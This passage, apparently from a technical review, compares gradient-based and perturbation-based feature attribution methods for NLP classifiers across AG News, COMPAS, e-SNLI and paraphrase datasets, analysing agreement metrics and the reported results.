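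These two comparisons don't establish that plain gradients agree with IG, because "gradient × input" doesn't mean the same thing in both. Wu and Ong multiplied each derivative by its embedding coordinate and took the L2 norm of the products, so their version has no sign and no cancellation between dimensions, much like the plain gradient they compared it with. The usual version adds up the signed products, as IG does. Also, Bastings and colleagues measured how high each method ranked a few planted words, and two methods can rank those words equally high while ordering the rest of the text differently. The direct overlap of 0.22 is better evidence than this indirect comparison, although it covers only the top tenth of the tokens.

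## Topic: a news classifier under six attribution methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared the plain gradient with integrated gradients on topic classification. They trained an LSTM on 120,000 AG News items to sort news items into four categories. The network had 300-dimensional word embeddings and a 256-unit LSTM layer, and it classified 90.67% of the 7,600 test items correctly.

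They then ran six attribution methods on every test item. Four use derivatives: the plain gradient, gradient × input, IG (with 500 steps), and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, use only the changes in the model's output across altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP resembles LIME but weights the copies so that its scores approximate Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of adding the words to an empty text.

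### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 mentioned different signs, 18 mentioned a different order among the top features, and 16 mentioned a different order between two particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

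All but one of the 25 thought that the scores themselves were not comparable between methods. That would be a reason not to use Pearson's r, and none of the six measures uses it. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) instead recommends Pearson's r, because tiny differences in score among unimportant words can scramble a ranking.

A headline that a classifier labels "business" shows how far the six measures can diverge. Suppose that gradient × input and IG give these scores:

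| Token | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| fire | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| sends | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| oil | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| prices | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| higher | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Ranking the words by absolute score and taking the top four (k = 4) gives:

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that both methods pick (top-k overlap) | 0.75 |
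| Sign agreement | share that both pick and give the same sign | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | share that both pick and put in exactly the same position | 0.25 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all the words | 0.89 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of words in the same order | 0.87 |

The two methods put 13 of the 15 pairs of words in the same order, but their signed rank agreement is zero. This is because "fire" is third in both lists but with opposite signs, and "oil" and "prices" have swapped places. Pairwise rank agreement is the closest of the six measures to Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, which is 0.73 here.

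Rank agreement is especially strict. Two methods could pick the same 11 words in the same order, except that one method ranks first the word that the other ranks last. Every word would then have a different position in the two lists, so rank agreement would be 0, although 45 of the 55 pairs of words would still be in the same order.

Sign agreement reveals little about the plain gradient on text. When a word's gradient is reduced to a norm, its score is always positive, so sign agreement only measures how many of the shared top words IG also scores as positive. Taking the mean instead allows negative scores, but their sign doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. In tabular data, each feature is a single number, so the sign of its derivative is meaningful. It can still differ from the sign of IG's score for a good reason. If predicted risk falls with age, the derivative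 for age is negative. For a defendant younger than the baseline age, IG multiplies that negative slope by a negative difference and gives age a positive score, because being young raised the predicted risk.

### The results on AG News

The gradient methods generally agreed better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP, by both rank correlation and feature agreement. The plain gradient and IG both belong to this group, but the finding describes the group as a whole, not that specific pair. Krishna and colleagues show the average for each pair of methods in a heatmap but do not state the value for the plain gradient and IG in their text.

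Krishna and colleagues report a feature agreement of 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient × input for k = 11. This k is about a quarter of the average length of an item, so the average item must be about 44 words long. Two random lists of 11 words out of 44 would share 2.75 words on average, a feature agreement of 0.25, while the plain gradient and gradient × input shared between six and seven. They cite this pair as an example of the better agreement among gradient methods, so the figure gives a sense of scale but is not an estimate for the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

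LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had 0.113. The closer agreement among gradient methods may not hold generally, since *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the least agreement in comparisons involving IG or gradient × input.

For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1, which Krishna and colleagues interpret as disagreement on more than 90% of the top words. But under both measures, a word that two methods rank highly but one place apart counts as a disagreement. Two unrelated rankings of 44 words would have the same word in a given position with a probability of 1/44, or about 0.02, so a rank agreement of 0.08 would be poor but still several times the chance level.

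### A different pattern on tabular data

Krishna and colleagues also used COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants by seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, degree of the charge, and whether they reoffended within two years. COMPAS is a commercial program that American judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as high or low risk.

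On these data, the plain gradient and IG consistently disagreed across the measures, values of k and models that Krishna and colleagues tried. Gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, and the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad. So the four methods formed two groups, according to whether they multiply by the input. On AG News, however, the plain gradient agreed relatively well with gradient × input, which is in the other group.

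One would expect the COMPAS result from a nearly linear model. In a linear model, gradient × input and zero-baseline IG give the same scores, while the plain gradient can rank the features differently, as with the two investments. Adding noise to the input does not change the slopes, so SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the plain gradient.

Multiplying by the input probably matters less on text than on tabular data. A tabular feature can be exactly zero, as a felony indicator is for a defendant charged with a misdemeanour. Gradient × input then removes it from the ranking, however large its derivative is. A word's embedding has 300 numbers that are rarely all close to zero, so a word with large derivatives will often have a large product too, though positive and negative terms may cancel. This may be why the plain gradient and gradient × input agreed better on AG News, but Krishna and colleagues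 did not test this explanation. IG may still differ from both on text, because an LSTM's derivatives can change a lot between the baseline and the text.

A recent comparison on brain scans gave a result similar to the one on COMPAS. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), IG and gradient × input had Pearson correlations of at least 0.96 in all the best configurations. The plain gradient's correlation with IG was negligible or negative in these configurations, and was −0.35 in one of them. Although the data are not text, this result makes it less likely that the split on COMPAS was peculiar to one small dataset.

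### The number of features

Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on tabular data. They also found more disagreement on German Credit, a loan-applicant dataset with 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. They suggest that more features allow more possible rankings, so two methods are less likely to produce the same one.

The comparison between COMPAS and AG News cannot test this idea, because too much else changed:

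| | COMPAS | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Network | feed-forward, three hidden layers | LSTM |
| Number of features | 7 | about 44 words |
| Each feature | one number | an embedding of 300 numbers |
| Classes | 2 | 4 |
| k | 5 | 11 |
| Feature agreement expected by chance | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement expected by chance | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The choice of k alone inflates feature agreement on COMPAS. Two sets of five features out of seven must have at least three in common, so the score cannot fall below 0.6 even if the methods rank the features in opposite orders. Unrelated methods would average 0.71, just under the 0.75 that Krishna and colleagues require before they treat a disagreement as trivial.

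German Credit is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained the same types of model on it. But their main evidence there is rank agreement and signed rank agreement, and the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 1/7 with seven features to 1/20 with twenty. Lower values would therefore appear even if the methods were just as similar.

Their appendix has a better test. They trained neural networks on four tabular datasets with 7, 20, 54 and 128 features and compared the methods using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels (0 and 0.5) do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest dataset. Both estimate every feature's effect from a limited number of altered inputs, which gets harder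 with more features, whereas a network's derivatives are exact for any number of features. The number of features therefore seems a poor explanation of why agreement between the plain gradient and IG varies.

The same paper's image results show how much the unit of explanation can matter. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. The two pairs differ in method as well as unit, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of having more features.

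Some indirect evidence from text suggests the opposite. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) used several of these measures to compare attention weights, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP, a relative of IG, on models that summarise news. Feature agreement and rank agreement rose when the researchers divided the articles into coherent segments. This fits the idea that more features mean more disagreement, but shorter texts also raise the rank agreement expected by chance, and the feature agreement too if k stays the same. The experiment did not include the plain gradient or standard IG.

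### Other topic data

Similar work on topic data leaves out the plain gradient. *Thermostat* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) is a large collection of ready-made attributions that covers the AG News test set and BERT-type models. It contains IG, LIME, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and gradient × activation, which is the same as gradient × input when the activations are the word embeddings. Researchers could use it to measure how far IG and gradient × input agree on AG News with newer networks than an LSTM, but they would have to compute the plain gradient themselves to compare it with IG. For 20 Newsgroups, researchers have compared gradients with attention weights, which is also only indirect evidence of how far IG and the plain gradient agree.

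Jukić and colleagues used only the questions about people and about other entities from TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for. This is close to a topic task, although the texts are much shorter than news items. Kendall's tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.15 on a bidirectional LSTM and 0.12 on DistilBERT. The LSTM value was the lowest among four datasets, well below the 0.35 for SST-2. On DistilBERT, all four values were between 0.10 and 0.13, so the kind of task made little difference there.

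These figures are indirect, and they don't mean that IG was an outlier among all methods. On the same questions, IG's tau with Gradient SHAP was 0.66 on the LSTM and 0.42 on DistilBERT. Gradient SHAP also averages derivatives between baselines and the input, so a close match is unsurprising.

### How practitioners choose between methods

To see what people do when methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues recruited 13 academic researchers and 12 data scientists and engineers from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. For each of five pairs of attributions for COMPAS predictions, participants said how much the two agreed and chose which one to rely on.

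In 68% of the responses, participants said that the attributions mostly or completely disagreed. This percentage doesn't measure how often methods disagree in practice, because the researchers picked the examples. According to the main text, they favoured examples with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose those with the highest rank correlation. Every participant who compared the plain gradient with IG saw some disagreement, and everyone who compared it with SmoothGrad saw some agreement, which matches the measurements on the same data.

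Participants did not agree on which method to trust, and answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but gradient × input in only 7.0% of those that involved it. In a third of the explanations for these choices, participants cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another 32%, they said one attribution fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the reasons for choosing IG, 86% were that its paper was better. One participant who declined to choose said the answer depended on whether one wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour, which is the difference between IG and the plain gradient.

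Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners about their everyday work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered disagreements between methods. Seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five did not know how to resolve the disagreement or did not try, and two used other measures, such as tests of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or have no solution, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. Most of the 19 worked with tabular data, and only six with text.

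## Inference: sentence pairs with human highlights

Many of the practitioners who preferred one attribution to another did so because it fitted their intuition. For natural language inference, researchers can measure that fit with the e-SNLI dataset, which adds human highlights to the SNLI sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. The 6,325 annotators highlighted the words that best explained the correct label, an average of about four per pair.

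Experiments on e-SNLI also give some direct evidence of how far the plain gradient and integrated gradients (IG) agree. This evidence is easy to misread because a popular software package uses the name "Integrated Gradient" for something other than IG.

### Six methods on e-SNLI

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), Jonathan Kamp, Lisa Beinborn and Antske Fokkens trained ten copies of DistilBERT on the 549,361 training pairs of e-SNLI, each from a different random seed, and kept the one whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. That copy's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 on the test set. They ran six attribution methods on the test pairs: the plain gradient, gradient × input, two versions of IG, LIME, and Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking groups of words.

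To compare the methods, the researchers introduced a measure called agreement@k. Each method selects its k highest-scoring tokens. A token's relevance is the share of methods that selected it, and agreement@k is the average relevance of all the tokens that at least one method selected. The average excludes tokens that no method selected, so the score doesn't rise when every method leaves out a word like "the".

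For the pair "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "The man is asleep", with k = 4, the plain gradient might select "playing", "guitar", "stage" and "asleep", while IG might select "playing", "asleep" and both occurrences of "man". The two shared tokens would each have a relevance of 1, and the other four 1/2. The sum is 4, and dividing by the six selected tokens gives an agreement of 0.67.

If the two methods selected no tokens in common, all eight tokens would have a relevance of 1/2 and the agreement would be 0.5, so the scale for two methods runs from 0.5 to 1. Agreement@k for a pair of methods is always (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard similarity of their selections. An agreement of 0.6 therefore means that both methods selected only a fifth of the tokens that either selected.

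The pairs of methods fell into three groups by level of agreement. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially for small k. The plain gradient agreed moderately with each of them. Every pair that included "Integrated Gradient" or gradient × input was in the lowest group. This is almost the reverse of the result on AG News, where the gradient methods agreed better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

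### Two methods called integrated gradients

The six attributions came from ferret, a package for running and comparing explanation methods on models like BERT (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, *ferret*, 2022). It offers both "Integrated Gradient" and "Integrated Gradient (x Input)". According to ferret's documented source code, the first averages the derivatives along the path but does not multiply by the difference between input and baseline. The second does, and the documentation of Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the implementation that ferret calls, confirms this. So the second method is IG, and the first is an averaged gradient whose scores do not satisfy completeness.

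Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens used version 0.4.1 of the package. If that version worked like the documented code, the method in the lowest group was the averaged gradient, and IG itself belongs in the medium group when paired with the plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP.

The reductions also differ, since ferret takes the L1 norm for the plain gradient but sums signed values for the other three gradient methods. The sign of that sum is meaningful for gradient × input and IG, but not for the averaged gradient. Cancellation between positive and negative derivatives could have put the averaged gradient in the lowest group regardless of the path.

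An example from Attanasio and colleagues shows how the signs of scores can affect agreement. They computed scores for the class "positive" on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", using a sentiment model based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The plain gradient gave "nap" the highest score of any word, 0.23, while IG gave it the lowest, −0.24. By absolute value, both methods rank "nap" first. The e-SNLI experiment selected the tokens with the highest signed scores, so it would have counted a word like "nap" as a disagreement.

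### The choice of k

Like top-k overlap, agreement@k rises with k even for unrelated methods, because larger selections from the same text are more likely to overlap. Both measures fall as texts get longer if k stays fixed. Two random selections of four tokens have an average agreement of 0.64 in a 10-token text, 0.56 in a 20-token text and 0.53 in a 40-token text. With k = 8, the average for a 20-token text is 0.63.

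*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* proposes peak detection to avoid a fixed k. A token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the average for the text. The number of peaks is used as k, so k can differ between texts and methods.

For example, suppose a method gives the tokens of "The man plays guitar on stage.", including the full stop, the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05. The average is 0.18. "Plays" and "stage" are peaks, so k is 2. A fixed k of 2 would have selected "plays" and "guitar" instead. Peak detection skips "guitar" because it treats neighbouring high scores as parts of one signal. This is reasonable when the two tokens belong to the same phrase, but less reasonable when the second token determines the label.

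Peak detection selected an average of 4.5 tokens per pair for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for the averaged gradient. A jagged sequence of scores has many peaks whether or not they are meaningful, since about one in three scores in a random sequence is higher than both its neighbours. Compared with a fixed k of 4, which is close to the average number of human highlights, peak detection raised agreement with the other methods by only 0.01 for the averaged gradient and 0.02 for gradient × input. Compared with k = 5, the gains were 0.00 and 0.01.

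Even these small gains may come from the larger selections. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) used the same model and six methods in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, and added a test against chance. They shuffled each method's scores within every text and measured the agreement between the original and shuffled scores. The averaged gradient's agreement was 0.60 with its own shuffled scores but 0.58 to 0.59 with the other five methods.

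They got better results by comparing each peak with the average of the positive scores only. This reduced the averaged gradient's selections from 7.3 tokens to 3.5 and its chance agreement to 0.55. It made no difference to the plain gradient, whose scores are all positive.

### The plain gradient against IG

Kamp and colleagues do not list the agreement of every pair with this improved threshold, but they give each method's lowest and highest agreement with the other five. This is enough for a direct comparison. The plain gradient's lowest agreement with any method was 0.58, and the averaged gradient's highest was also 0.58, so their agreement with each other must have been 0.58. The same reasoning gives a range for IG:

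| Compared with the plain gradient | Agreement on tokens | Agreement on phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient ("Integrated Gradient") | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| IG ("Integrated Gradient × Input") | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| The plain gradient's own scores, shuffled | 0.56 | 0.64 |

An agreement of 0.58 to 0.65 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.16 to 0.30. The plain gradient selected 4.6 tokens per text and IG selected 3.8, so they shared between one and two tokens. This overlap is better than chance, though perhaps only slightly.

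The plain gradient's highest agreement was 0.68, which must have been with LIME or Partition SHAP, since neither version of IG nor gradient × input had an agreement above 0.65 with any method. So on this model, the plain gradient agreed more with a method that doesn't use derivatives than with IG.

### Words and phrases

Some of the disagreement is systematic. With k = 4, about 10% of the tokens that IG, the averaged gradient and gradient × input selected were punctuation marks. Stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") made up about 40% of the averaged gradient's selections. The plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP selected much the same kinds of words as the human annotators, and the plain gradient selected the highest proportion of nouns of the six methods. The differences between the plain gradient and both versions of IG in their shares of stop words, punctuation and parts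 of speech were statistically significant.

Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model relied on punctuation. In nearly every pair, both sentences end in a full stop, so the full stops can hardly indicate the label. They suggest that some methods find the approximate location of the important information but not the exact token. A simpler explanation may also be that the three methods that selected more punctuation are the three whose signed values ferret adds up. If an important noun counts against the predicted class, or if its derivatives cancel, it drops down the ranking and an unimportant token takes its place.

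Two-word noun phrases like "the guitar" show how this affects agreement. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 determiner-noun phrases in which the plain gradient and gradient × input each selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. Gradient × input selected the determiner in nearly half of those cases, and the two methods seldom both selected the whole phrase. These figures are only indirect evidence about IG, although IG's preferences were closer to gradient × input's than to the plain gradient's.

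If one method selects "the" and another selects "guitar" in the same phrase, counting this as a complete disagreement seems harsh, so Kamp and colleagues also compared phrases. A parser divided the texts, which averaged 24.4 tokens, into an average of 15.3 phrases each, with punctuation marks counted separately. Two methods agreed on a phrase if each had selected at least one token in it. With the original form of peak detection, average agreement over all pairs of methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases.

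The larger units probably account for most of this increase. Kamp and colleagues compare the two averages with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57, which makes phrases look much better. But those baselines assume that every method selects exactly four tokens, while peak detection usually selects more. The shuffled scores are a fairer baseline because they keep each method's own peaks. Averaged over the six methods, they are 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods beat chance by about 0.03 in both cases.

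The table above allows a similar conclusion about the plain gradient and IG. Their agreement on phrases was between 0.64 and 0.69, and the plain gradient's agreement with its own shuffled scores was 0.64.

### The match with human highlights

In the 2023 experiment, LIME and Partition SHAP matched the human highlights better than the gradient methods did, and the plain gradient was the best match among the gradient methods. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Kerem Zaman and Yonatan Belinkov, gives exact figures and shows how strongly they depend on the reduction. The experiment used three BERT-base models trained on SNLI and a padding-token baseline for IG.

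Zaman and Belinkov measured the match by mean average precision, which is higher when the highlighted words come nearer the top of a method's ranking. At each highlighted word, one calculates the share of words down to that point that people had highlighted, and then averages these shares. If the highlighted words are first and fourth, for example, the result is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. These were the averages over the e-SNLI texts, with attributions for the predicted class:

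| Reduction | Plain gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.653 | not tested |
| Mean of signed values | 0.413 | 0.473 |

The paper labels the 0.413 figure as guided backpropagation. This method changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and BERT uses GELU, so on BERT it should be identical to the plain gradient. The results confirm this, since the two methods have exactly the same scores whenever both use the L2 norm.

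The plain gradient matched the highlights slightly better than IG when both used the L2 norm, but IG was ahead when both used signed means. In their usual forms, the absolute plain gradient scored 0.18 higher than signed IG, but most of that gap disappears when both methods use the same reduction. Comparing only the usual forms might therefore lead someone to conclude that the plain gradient was far more plausible. These figures are only indirect evidence of agreement between the two methods.

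LIME scored only 0.407 here, far below the score for the plain gradient's norms, although it was one of the two best methods in the 2023 experiment. Zaman and Belinkov gave it 50 altered copies of each text, which may be too few. Earlier findings also differ. The 2023 paper cites Ding and Koehn (2021) as finding IG more plausible than the plain gradient, and Atanasova and colleagues (2020) as finding that the plain gradient matched people better than LIME-like methods did.

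### A test with translations

To test faithfulness, Zaman and Belinkov started from Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They used translations as the similar inputs. Unlike texts with deleted words, translations are normal sentences like those a multilingual model is trained on.

They trained multilingual BERT and XLM-R, each with three random seeds, on the English pairs of MNLI. They then calculated attributions for English test pairs and for their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. An alignment program matched the words. If "8pm" corresponded to the German "20 Uhr", for instance, they added the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compared the sum with the score of "8pm". The result of the test is the Spearman correlation between the English scores and the aligned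 foreign ones, averaged over texts and languages:

| Score | Both models | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient, signed mean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| IG, signed mean | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Length of the word's embedding | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

These correlations compare each method with itself in another language, so they are indirect too. IG with the L2 norm did better than the plain gradient on XLM-R and worse on multilingual BERT. The signed mean of the plain gradient showed no consistency across languages. Gradient × input with the L2 norm had the best score in the paper, 0.72, and Zaman and Belinkov recommend it as the most faithful choice.

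The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that recommendation. The length of a word's embedding has nothing to do with which class the model predicts or why, yet it was more consistent across languages than either the plain gradient or IG. So a score can be very consistent without explaining the prediction, even though consistency is necessary for faithfulness on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle. Gradient × input and IG both multiply derivatives by quantities that depend on the embeddings, so with the L2 norm, part of their consistency may come from the embeddings' lengths.

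Across seven languages, the correlations averaged over all methods were also lower where the models were less accurate. For example, they were 0.38 for German and 0.14 for Thai. So the test partly measures how well the model performs in the other language.

Zaman and Belinkov also deleted the top-ranked English words and measured the fall in the predicted probability. With the L2 norm, the average fall was 0.316 for the plain gradient, 0.310 for IG and 0.311 for the length of the embedding. They argue that the unnatural texts left after deletion add too much noise for this test to distinguish the methods.

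### Human highlights and the model's reasons

The plain gradient's close match with the highlights is evidence of faithfulness only if DistilBERT and BERT use the words that people consider important. They may not, as with the BERT models that relied on explicit ratings in IMDb reviews. An inference model might learn, for example, that hypotheses containing "asleep" are usually contradictions, because the people who wrote the training data often used that word to contradict a premise. It could then label the guitar pair correctly without using "playing", although people would highlight both words.

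In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested how much models depend on the words outside the highlights. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, and compared each model's probability for the correct class on the full text with its probability on the highlighted words alone. On e-SNLI, where people had highlighted 21% of the tokens, BERT's result differed greatly from those of the other three models. Across all tasks, BERT's probability for the correct class tended to fall when the other words were removed, while ModernBERT's tended to rise.

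The researchers acknowledge that the highlighted words alone are not a normal text, and that the models may react differently to the missing grammar. But if the models do rely on different words, no single set of highlights can be correct for all of them. An attribution method that matched the highlights equally well on every model would then be unfaithful to some.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) also treats the two properties separately, measuring both for large language models on e-SNLI with methods that include gradient × input. It links the difficulty of testing faithfulness to models that perform poorly on the task or give nearly the same answer every time. Deleting important words may not change such a model's prediction, even when the attribution is good.

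### Pairs, models and metrics

There is good reason to expect low agreement on sentence pairs. To detect a contradiction, a model has to compare words across the two texts, so the effect of "playing" in one text depends on "asleep" in the other. As in the product example, this dependence can make the plain gradient and IG disagree even without saturation.

There is only indirect evidence that the pair format affects agreement between plain gradients and IG. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared IG, DeepLIFT, LIME, two SHAP methods and attention weights, and found particularly low agreement on pair tasks and on the more complex, BERT-like model. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), which includes SNLI and MNLI results for IG against DeepLIFT, also found that strong correlations between attribution methods occurred mostly on single texts. Neither experiment included the plain gradient. The e-SNLI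 experiments did, but they had no single-text task for comparison, so they can't show whether the pair format lowered its agreement with IG.

The pair format may also affect IG through the baseline. In ferret's documented code, the baseline keeps the special tokens at the beginning and end but replaces everything between them with padding, including the token that separates the premise from the hypothesis. The path therefore starts from a text that is not a pair. Some of the change in the class score along the path may come from the separator appearing, and IG attributes that part to the separator or to words that interact with it.

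Other differences cannot come from the pair format. IG overtakes the plain gradient on the translation test when XLM-R replaces multilingual BERT, and since the task and texts stay the same, the model must be responsible. The plain gradient's match with human highlights falls from 0.653 to 0.413 when only the reduction of the derivatives changes. The low agreement in the two DistilBERT experiments could come from the pair format, the model or the reduction, since they compared an unsigned score with signed ones, on one model and one pair task.

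*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) evaluates IG, Shapley values and attention on 4,000 SNLI test pairs, including how well they match human annotations. It omits the plain gradient, so it does not compare the two gradient methods. It addresses the problem of comparing words across two texts by using versions of its three methods that score pairs of tokens instead of single tokens.

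## Paraphrase and the other tasks compared through attention weights

One could test whether sentence pairs lower the agreement between plain gradients and IG by running both methods on the same kind of model, with single texts and with pairs. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) came close in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. They trained LSTMs of one design on sentiment, topic, inference and paraphrase data, and computed gradients and IG for all of them. But they were studying attention, so they correlated each method with the model's attention weights rather than with the other method. All of their figures are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the two methods agree, although they do limit what the direct correlation can be.

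### Attention weights in an LSTM

An LSTM produces a hidden state after each token, which is a list of numbers (256 in these models) that reflects the token and the text before it. A classifier with attention makes its prediction from a weighted average of the hidden states:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t and αₜ is its attention weight. A small sub-network scores each hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Since every token has one weight, people often treat the weights as an explanation of the prediction.

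For a pair task, one LSTM reads each text, and the attention weights in one text also depend on the last hidden state of the other. Mohankumar and colleagues give the example of two Quora questions, "What is the best way to improve my spoken English soon?" and "How can I improve my English speaking ability?" The attention weights cover only the words of the second question, so a correlation with attention can't show how gradients and IG score the words of the first.

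Attention weights mean little if the hidden states are all alike. Suppose a text has two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If their hidden states are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the weighted average is (0.98, 0.92), and swapping the weights gives (0.92, 0.98), which is nearly the same. But if the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the swap changes the average from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8).

Mohankumar and colleagues measure this similarity by conicity, the mean cosine between each hidden state and the average of all the hidden states. It is 0.999 for the first pair of hidden states above and 0.71 for the second. The vectors in the second pair are perpendicular, but their conicity is well above zero because each vector is part of the average. For n vectors in random directions, conicity is about 1/√n, so its chance level is lower for longer texts. In a vanilla LSTM, conicity was 0.68 on SST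 and 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.25 and 0.08 for random vectors.

The Diversity LSTM is the same network trained with a penalty on conicity. On most datasets, the penalty also raises the correlation of attention with gradients and IG. The model's conicity was 0.20 on SST and 0.08 on IMDB. It lost at most about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy relative to the vanilla LSTM on the five datasets compared below.

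### Correlations with attention

For each test text, Mohankumar and colleagues normalised the scores of each method into a distribution over the words and calculated Pearson's r between this distribution and the attention weights. These are the means:

| Dataset | Task | Vanilla LSTM: gradients | Vanilla LSTM: IG | Diversity LSTM: gradients | Diversity LSTM: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
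| IMDB | sentiment | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | topic | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| SNLI | inference | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Quora Question Pairs | paraphrase | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The vanilla LSTM's correlations are lowest on the paraphrase data. Random vectors there have a conicity of 0.30, which implies that the questions have about a dozen tokens. On texts this short, two unrelated sets of scores would have a mean correlation of zero with a standard deviation of about 0.3. For IG, the mean was −0.06 and the standard deviation was 0.34, so on average IG and attention showed no sign of being related.

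This may be due more to the attention weights than to IG. On the Quora data, the vanilla LSTM gave 23.0% of its attention to punctuation marks, which made up only 11.6% of the tokens. In the Diversity LSTM, punctuation's share of the attention fell to 3.4% and both correlations rose, although IG's was still only 0.21.

Gradients correlate better with attention than IG does in all ten comparisons in the table. Some of the gradients' correlation with attention comes from the model's structure. If the hidden state hₜ changes slightly, the average c changes by αₜ times as much. The change in hₜ also alters the attention weights, but because of the softmax derivative, this effect is proportional to αₜ too. The derivative with respect to a hidden state therefore always contains its attention weight as a factor. This relationship is weaker for words, because each word also affects later hidden states.

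The attention weights along IG's path from the baseline differ from those for the actual text. This may be why IG agrees less closely with attention, though Mohankumar and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, attention is not a neutral standard for comparing the two methods.

Their results for Amazon reviews, another sentiment dataset, are probably not usable. Gradients and IG have identical correlations with attention, at 0.43 ± 0.19 for the vanilla LSTM and 0.77 ± 0.14 for the Diversity LSTM. But their Jensen–Shannon divergences from attention in the vanilla LSTM differ, at 0.17 for gradients and 0.21 for IG. The two methods therefore cannot have produced the same scores, and one set of correlations may be a misprinted copy of the other.

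### Which gradient?

It is also unclear whether "gradients" in these results means the plain gradient, because Mohankumar and colleagues do not say how they reduce each word's gradient to a single score. They took most of their datasets from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which does give a formula. Jain and Wallace differentiate the output with respect to the 1 in a word's one-hot vector and take the absolute value. This equals the absolute value of gradient × input, by the derivation of Denil and colleagues.

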